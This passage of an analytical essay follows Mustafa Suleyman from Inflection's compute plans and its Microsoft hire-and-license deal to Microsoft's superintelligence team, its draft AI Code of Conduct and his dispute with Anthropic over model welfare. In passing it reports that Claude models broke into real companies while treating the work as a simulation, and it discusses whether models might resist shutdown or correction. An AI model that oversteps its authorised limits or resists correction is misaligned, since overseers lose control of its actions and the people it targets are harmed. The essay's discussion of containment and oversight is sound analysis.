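The sum is simple. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers commonly used for training. Large clusters lose much of that to communication and delays, so 40 per cent utilisation is a fair assumption. Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent when it trained Llama 3.1 405B on the same type of chip. A training run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, would then give:

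22,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁵ operations

That is three to four times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵. A model with 100 times GPT-4's training compute would have taken the whole cluster about seven and a half years. Inflection could have shortened this with 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles the chip's speed. Even with that and 50 per cent utilisation, the run would have taken three years, twice as long as Suleyman allowed. Wiblin had mentioned a range of 10 to 100 times GPT-4, and the cluster could have trained a model at the low end in about nine months.

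The models Inflection released were much smaller. Inflection said it trained Inflection-2, released in November 2023, on 5,000 H100s with about 10²⁵ operations, roughly half the estimate for GPT-4. The company also said Inflection-2.5 came close to GPT-4's scores with 40 per cent of GPT-4's training compute. Suleyman had told Wiblin, "We're training models that are bigger than GPT-4, right?" Inflection did not release any such model before he left.

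He also predicted that within three years, by September 2026, the industry would be training models 1,000 times larger. Training one would take about 2 × 10²⁸ operations. Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10²⁶. This is about five times the estimate for GPT-4, the same increase Suleyman had given for the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply there points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. Even so, a model of the size Suleyman predicted would need 200 times the figure Kaplan disclosed.

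His forecast was also hard to reconcile with another one from the same interview. He dismissed talk of a $10 billion training run as at least five years away and said that people's "math is often wrong on these things". Altman had said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, so a run 1,000 times larger would have cost over $100 billion at the prices of the time. Suleyman expected each new generation of chips to give two to three times as much computation per dollar. Two generations at the higher rate would reduce the cost to about $11 billion, so his forecast implied a run of roughly the size he had dismissed.

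Better algorithms produced much of the improvement that Suleyman expected from scale. At the rate worked out above, Inflection's planned cluster could have performed 10²⁶ operations in about four and a half months, so a start-up in 2024 would have had enough chips to train many of Anthropic's 2026 models if it had known how. This is a problem for any plan to contain AI by controlling chips. It also suggests that a lack of computing power was not Inflection's main difficulty.

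### The deal with Microsoft

On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman to run a new division, Microsoft AI, with Simonyan as its chief scientist. Almost all of Inflection's staff went with them, around 70 people according to Neowin's *There willl be no EU investigation for Microsoft's acquisition of AI startup*. Microsoft made what has become known as a hire-and-license deal, in which a large company hires a start-up's staff and licenses its technology without buying the start-up.

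The American Action Forum, a US policy institute, puts the price at $620 million for the licence and $30 million for Inflection's agreement not to sue over the hiring. The CMA's published decision describes the agreements, with the sums removed. Microsoft received a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property, extended an existing line of credit and acquired computing clusters. So few people remained at Inflection that Microsoft agreed to lend some of its new employees back to provide technical support.

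Inflection used the money to pay off its investors, who reportedly received 1.1 to 1.5 times what they had put in, depending on when they invested. The reported $650 million is half of the $1.3 billion raised in 2023, so the company must have had other money, or some of the investment had not been in cash. Microsoft was itself an investor, and Hoffman sat on the boards of both companies.

Microsoft told the regulator that it had no use for a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark, because it already had an assistant, Copilot. It also argued that subscriptions were unlikely to pay for Inflection's model development, given how few people used Pi. According to another submission, the deal let the team keep working on consumer AI with Microsoft's money, while the rest of Inflection turned to business customers. The regulator found these explanations broadly consistent with the evidence,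 although some Microsoft documents pointed to other motives, which the regulator redacted. The two companies had a letter of intent by 1 March, about a week before Inflection launched Inflection-2.5 as "the world's best personal AI".

A less flattering explanation is that the structure helped Microsoft avoid a merger review. In 2024 companies generally had to report US acquisitions worth $119.5 million or more. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US competition authorities, demanded documents going back two years to find out whether Microsoft had designed the deal to gain control of Inflection without a review (Redmond Channel Partner, 2024). The investigation does not prove that motive, and Microsoft also had an innocent reason not to buy the whole company, since it was not interested in Pi.

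### What the regulators did

Microsoft argued that it had merely hired people in an open labour market and taken a licence so that they could work without fear of being sued. But Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that the deal was legally a merger. It reasoned that a team with shared projects and know-how can count as a business, even if each member signs a separate contract, and that Microsoft could not have assembled the same team by recruiting people one at a time.

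The regulator then cleared it because Inflection was too weak for its loss to harm competition. The company had no strong advantage in innovation, and rivals could easily copy Pi's features if customers came to value them.

Inflection's revenue was too small to trigger a British review. The regulator had jurisdiction under a more flexible test, which applies when two businesses together supply at least 25 per cent of a service in the UK. Because Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, the regulator counted ChatGPT with Microsoft's products, which brought the group's share of UK chatbot visits to 60 to 70 per cent. Pi contributed less than 5 per cent.

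The European Union could not review the deal. Seven member states had asked the European Commission to examine it, but on 3 September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that states cannot refer a merger that they have no power to review themselves. The European Commission (2024) announced that all seven had withdrawn their requests. The Dutch competition authority, ACM, explained that the deal fell below its thresholds and that it did not yet have the power to review smaller deals. MLex's *Microsoft-Inflection deal to escape EU review despite national requests* (2024) reported that the Commission still regarded the deal as a merger, partly because the deal had led Inflection to change its strategy. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, came to a similar view in *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024), but Inflection did too little business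 in Germany for a review.

In the United States, the FTC widened its questions to the rest of Microsoft's AI business, including its investment in OpenAI, according to Fortune (2025). The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, began a broader examination of hire-and-license deals in January 2026. No regulator had unwound one by then, according to The Star's *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). In June, Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the FTC had become better at spotting such deals before they closed and was studying whether its existing powers were enough. Later hire-and-license deals include Amazon's with Adept, Google's with Character.AI and Windsurf, and Nvidia's $20 billion deal with Groq. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) describes the last two.

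Inflection continued under a new chief executive, Sean White. It offered its model to businesses, including through Microsoft's cloud, although Suleyman had told Wiblin it did not do this. In August 2024, to save computing power, it limited how many messages free users could send to Pi, which had been the company's main focus. It also let them export their conversations, which made it easier to switch to another chatbot.

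### The defence after the deal

The deal gives limited support to Suleyman's claim that one company's withdrawal would not stop the race. Inflection gave up on personal AI, and its competitors went on much as before. But its researchers, their knowledge and the computing clusters moved to a company with far more money, so this was not a true withdrawal. We can therefore learn little from the deal about what would have happened if Suleyman had used his talents and his investors' $1.3 billion for something else.

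Taking part in AI development did give Suleyman influence, though mostly for himself. He left Inflection, a small laboratory, to run consumer AI at Microsoft, one of the world's largest companies. Inflection's public benefit status bound its own directors, not Microsoft's. Inflection's decision to stay away from superintelligence didn't bind Microsoft either, and Suleyman has since set up a team there to build a form of it.

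The deal is hardest to reconcile with Suleyman's argument about the spread of power. Moving a laboratory into Microsoft looks like an improvement if the main danger is that too many people will control powerful AI, but he had told Wiblin in the same answer that centralised power was "also equally bad", because it could lead to authoritarianism. Pi was too small for the deal to change the balance of the market by much, but the deal made an independent laboratory part of a company that already had a large stake in OpenAI, and it gave other large companies a model to follow. Only the British regulator ruled on the deal's effects, and it considered whether customers would lose a worthwhile competitor, not whether Microsoft would have too much power over AI.

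## What became of containment at Microsoft?

For his first year and a half at Microsoft, Suleyman worked mainly on consumer products, especially the Copilot assistant. Microsoft got its most capable models from OpenAI. In its voluntary commitments of July 2023, Microsoft (2023) referred to its own highly capable models only as ones it "may train itself in the future". Its contract with OpenAI also kept it from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI) independently.

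A new deal between the two companies lifted that restriction in October 2025. Microsoft could now "independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties", as *Microsoft AI says it'll make superintelligent AI* reported, and it could use OpenAI's intellectual property to do so. On 6 November Suleyman announced the MAI (Microsoft AI) Superintelligence Team, which he would lead. In 2026 Microsoft reorganised Copilot and promoted a former Snap executive, while Suleyman shifted to AI models, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026).

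By September 2026 Microsoft offered its own models for reasoning, programming, images, speech and transcription. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* web page advertises leading accuracy for the transcription model and top results on a programming test for the reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, but calls that model's reasoning only "competitive". Lichtenberg's *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’* (2026) reports that Suleyman said Microsoft was "deliberately" two or perhaps three months behind the frontier because being at the very front costs so much. If he is right, Microsoft is roughly level with the best open-weight model, though outsiders can't tell how much of the gap is deliberate.

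### Humanist superintelligence

Suleyman explains the new team's purpose in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025). He writes that Microsoft will build humanist superintelligence, very capable AI that stays under human control, has limited autonomy and tends to focus on specific domains, rather than an "unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy". He expects humanist superintelligence to be easier to align and contain.

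His main example is medicine. The New England Journal of Medicine publishes a difficult diagnostic case in each issue, and Microsoft's MAI-DxO system solved 85 per cent of them. Suleyman says human doctors solve about 20 per cent at most and order many more expensive tests. He predicts "medical superintelligence" within a few years.

The plan follows from *The Coming Wave*, which argues that four features make AI hard to contain. Humanist superintelligence would limit two of them, general usefulness and growing autonomy. But MAI-DxO is a program that coordinates other AI models. Its medical focus comes from how Microsoft uses those models, which may themselves be as general as any others. Another of Suleyman's examples, an AI companion that helps everyone learn, work and cope with daily life, is hardly limited to one domain. Neither is MAI-Thinking-1, which Microsoft markets for "the complex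 problems that matter most".

Suleyman also concedes that the approach has a competitive disadvantage, because less safe kinds of superintelligence might develop faster and operate more freely. He calls this a collective action problem and thinks solving it will take coordination between companies and governments, but he doesn't explain how to achieve that coordination.

In the announcement of his superintelligence team, Suleyman writes that a superintelligence that keeps improving itself would have to be contained and aligned "not just once, but constantly, in perpetuity", and that every laboratory, start-up and government would have to take part. He says that nobody he has met, including developers, safety researchers and policy experts, has a "reassuring answer" to how to guarantee that it is safe, and he invites readers to rebut him. Until someone finds an answer, he wants to keep every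 option open, including paths away from superintelligence. It is unusual for the head of a superintelligence team to say this when announcing it.

### From controlling a technology to controlling a system

In the book, containment meant a society's power to limit a technology or shut it down. In the 2025 essay, Suleyman uses "contain" to mean "secure and control" and "align" to mean making a system "care" enough about humans not to harm them. Containment now means external limits on what a single AI system can do, as distinct from alignment, which concerns what the system is inclined to do.

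A company that trains a model that always obeys its user and never resists shutdown, and then publishes the weights, has contained the model in the newer sense. But it may have caused a serious failure of containment in the book's sense, because anyone can now use the model to attack a hospital. The newer sense also makes the developer mainly responsible for containment, whereas the book's proposals relied heavily on governments.

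This is a change of emphasis more than a break. In 2023 Suleyman mostly feared what people would do with AI, and by late 2025 he was writing mostly about what AI might do by itself. But the book's first step already included an off switch, and in the essay he still worries about "bad actors" and "crazy garage tinkerers".

At the time of the 2023 interview, Inflection was not building superintelligence, and Suleyman thought the subject distracted policymakers. Two years later, he was leading Microsoft's superintelligence team.

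One explanation is that the evidence changed his mind. In the essay he says that models capable of step-by-step reasoning had passed "an inflection point on the journey towards superintelligence". In September 2026 he told Fortune that within a few years models had gone from struggling to write a coherent sentence to writing flawless code and breaching systems, as Herrera reported in *Microsoft AI chief* (2026). The improvement in writing doesn't support this explanation, since GPT-4 could write coherent essays before the Wiblin interview. The ability to breach systems is better evidence, because it meets the test he set in 2023 for expecting danger sooner. His advice that year to avoid the subject with officials was also only tactical.

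The other explanation is that the change suited his employer. Microsoft gained the right to pursue AGI in October 2025, and Suleyman announced the team about a week later. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models came the following summer, so they cannot have prompted the decision.

Both explanations are probably true, but better models are a stronger reason to talk more about superintelligence than to build it, especially for someone who says that nobody knows how to make it safe. Suleyman answers that Microsoft is building a safer alternative. That could show that the benefits of AI don't require unlimited autonomy, but only if the alternative is different in practice as well as in name.

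### The draft Code of Conduct

Microsoft set out what the difference would be on 14 September 2026, when it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its in-house models. The draft runs to 37 pages, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026) quotes its description of "containing, controlling, and aligning" superintelligence as one of humanity's greatest challenges. These are its main rules, as summarised in Gibson's *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (2026):

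- **Chain of command.** The Code outranks the wishes of users, and neither they nor operators, the businesses that deploy a model, can override its red lines. Text that a model reads on a web page or in a file can't change the core rules either.
- **Shutdown.** A model must not resist when authorised people correct it, modify it or shut it down completely.
- **Openness.** It must keep its reasoning visible, and must not hide its actions or use deception to escape human oversight.
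- **Scope.** It must stay within the limits that operators set and must not expand its own goals. If it delegates work to another AI system, that system must follow limits at least as strict and obey shutdown instructions.
- **Cyberattacks.** It must not carry out or assist an attack, which rules out exploit code, intrusion procedures, target planning and ways to avoid detection.

The Code also forbids help with weapons of mass destruction. Suleyman proposed a similar rule to Wiblin, although here a company is adopting it voluntarily for its own products.

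The rule on cyberattacks, a ban that no operator can lift, would make Microsoft's models less useful to security testers, who also write exploit code, to find out whether a flaw in a client's system is serious. Suleyman wanted testers of this kind to audit AI companies. But a ban without exceptions is also harder for a model to reason its way around. Under a strict ban, believing that "this is only a simulation" would not have justified the actions of the Claude models that broke into real companies.

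The bigger weakness is that most of these rules concern what Suleyman's own essay calls alignment. They describe how a model should behave and work only if training makes it behave that way. For example, one rule requires a model to pass its limits on to its sub-agents, but a model that has already ignored those limits may well fail to do so. A developer still needs external limits in case training fails, such as isolated test environments, restricted permissions and a shutdown mechanism that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation.

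Microsoft cited the recent hacking by AI agents as proof that there was "no time to waste". But it was not using the principles to train its models when it published them, Woollacott reported in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (2026). Microsoft opened a six-week public consultation and promised a revised version towards the end of the year, which would guide development from 2027. It does not appear to have published that version by early December.

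Until then, Microsoft's models are subject to older promises and to the law. In 2023 Microsoft promised to have independent outside experts attack any new, highly capable model it trained, before release, and to share summaries of the results with "key stakeholders". In February 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which lists capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. Microsoft decides which capabilities to list, models how each could cause harm, and uses the results to plan its tests. The EU and California laws add outside enforcement for models above their computing thresholds.

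### The dispute over model welfare

Two days after releasing the Code, Suleyman criticised a competitor's equivalent, Anthropic's constitution. Anthropic published the constitution in January 2026 and trains Claude partly on it. In it, Anthropic tells Claude that it is not sure whether Claude is a "moral patient" (a being whose interests matter morally), but considers the question "live enough to warrant caution".

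Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, argues that this is dangerous. He believes that current AI systems are "internally hollow" and feel nothing, but his argument about control doesn't depend on that. A model learns from its training documents what kind of thing it is. If they suggest that it may be conscious and may deserve protection, he expects it to act as if it were entitled to freedoms and rights, which may make it much harder to switch off or correct. He thinks it is already hard to control something more capable than all of humanity, and that it "may well be impossible" if the system also believes it has rights.

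*Microsoft AI chief calls out Anthropic’s approach to AI consciousness* (Dastin, 2026) reports that Suleyman wants developers to remove all speculation about consciousness from training documents. He argues that Claude's remarks about its possible feelings are not independent evidence that it has any, because its training encourages such remarks. He credits Anthropic with "seriousness and good faith" and says that both companies want to keep superintelligence under control.

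Anthropic holds that nobody knows whether Claude has morally relevant interests, and that this uncertainty justifies some precautions that require few resources. One precaution lets some Claude models end a conversation. Suleyman described it as letting Claude leave when it "feels like it's getting offended or upset". Lichtenberg notes that Anthropic says the feature is for rare, extreme cases of persistently harmful or abusive users.

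Suleyman's mechanism is plausible, since such a document is meant to shape a model's behaviour. Researchers could test his prediction by training two otherwise identical models, one with the passages on welfare and one without, and comparing how often each resists shutdown. An effect in either direction seems possible, since a model that expects its developers to take its interests seriously might fear them less and so resist less.

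His point about evidence also applies to his own proposal. If training Claude to wonder about its feelings makes its statements worthless as evidence, then training a model to deny having feelings makes its denials worthless too. Removing the subject from the documents would be more neutral, though a model would still have been trained on a lot of human writing about conscious machines.

Suleyman's later statements are hard to reconcile. *微软AI负责人警告：别让AI拥有自己的意识* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 虎嗅, reported that on 1 November he posted an essay against building conscious superintelligence, in which he wrote that any evidence of consciousness in AI must be made public immediately. WTKG's *Microsoft AI CEO Warns Against Conscious AI Development* (2026) reported his concern that conscious AI could compete with people for resources. A few days later he said he would consider rights for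 AI if he saw evidence that it was conscious, according to Landymore's *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights* (2026).

But in December he told the Fortune conference that consciousness is the capacity to suffer, and that suffering requires a "biologically instantiated pain network". When the interviewer, Jeremy Kahn, mentioned research that had found internal patterns in models that work somewhat like pain, Suleyman replied that they had no counterpart in biology. On that definition, no discovery about a digital system could count as evidence of consciousness, so his offer to consider such evidence means little. Many philosophers would also reject the definition because it assumes, without argument, that a mind needs a biological body, though his argument about control doesn't depend on it.

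### Pace, disclosure and timelines

The Code and the essay on welfare appeared during an argument about whether to slow AI development. A few days earlier, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published a plan for a slowdown and promised independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to the company. Bishop reported that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed "deliberate pacing".

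Suleyman asked for less than Amodei did. "Now's the time for coordination," he told Herrera, and he defined coordination as disclosing a model's capabilities to "responsible third parties". He said laboratories had discussed embedded evaluators for years, but still had to find a neutral organisation, decide what the evaluators would do, set a start date and settle the details with regulators. He would not say whether Microsoft was involved in any forthcoming safety pact.

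Outsiders would learn more from the disclosure of capabilities than from the disclosure of model size that Suleyman proposed in 2023. The obstacles are real too, but none of them stops a company from acting first. Amodei made his promise without waiting for an industry agreement. Microsoft had already committed to outside testing in 2023, and Suleyman had told Wiblin that commercial security firms could do such work. He could have offered Microsoft's models for the first trial.

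He was also less willing to discuss extreme risks as probabilities. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, had put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity at more than 10 per cent. Suleyman called this "not really a helpful frame", though he had himself expressed such a risk as a percentage in 2023.

Suleyman's forecasts of AI's abilities have become bolder since 2023, though they shifted during 2026. In February he told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most computer-based tasks within a year to 18 months, and he named accounting, law, marketing and project management. *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks* (Okemwa, 2026) reports that in June he said AI would take over mundane tasks in that period but not white-collar jobs. The two positions are compatible if most jobs include work besides computer tasks, but the second is much less alarming. On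 7 December he told the Fortune conference that models would exceed human performance on "many, if not most" digital knowledge tasks, "likely in '27, but certainly by '28".

"Certainly" is too strong, given his record. At the same event he said that training runs with 1,000 times today's computing power were already "baked into the system". He made a similar forecast in 2023, and it did not come true on time. But capabilities have still advanced quickly, so the forecast for knowledge work could come true. If it does, Microsoft will have started training its models on the Code at most a year or two before those models outperform people at much of their work.
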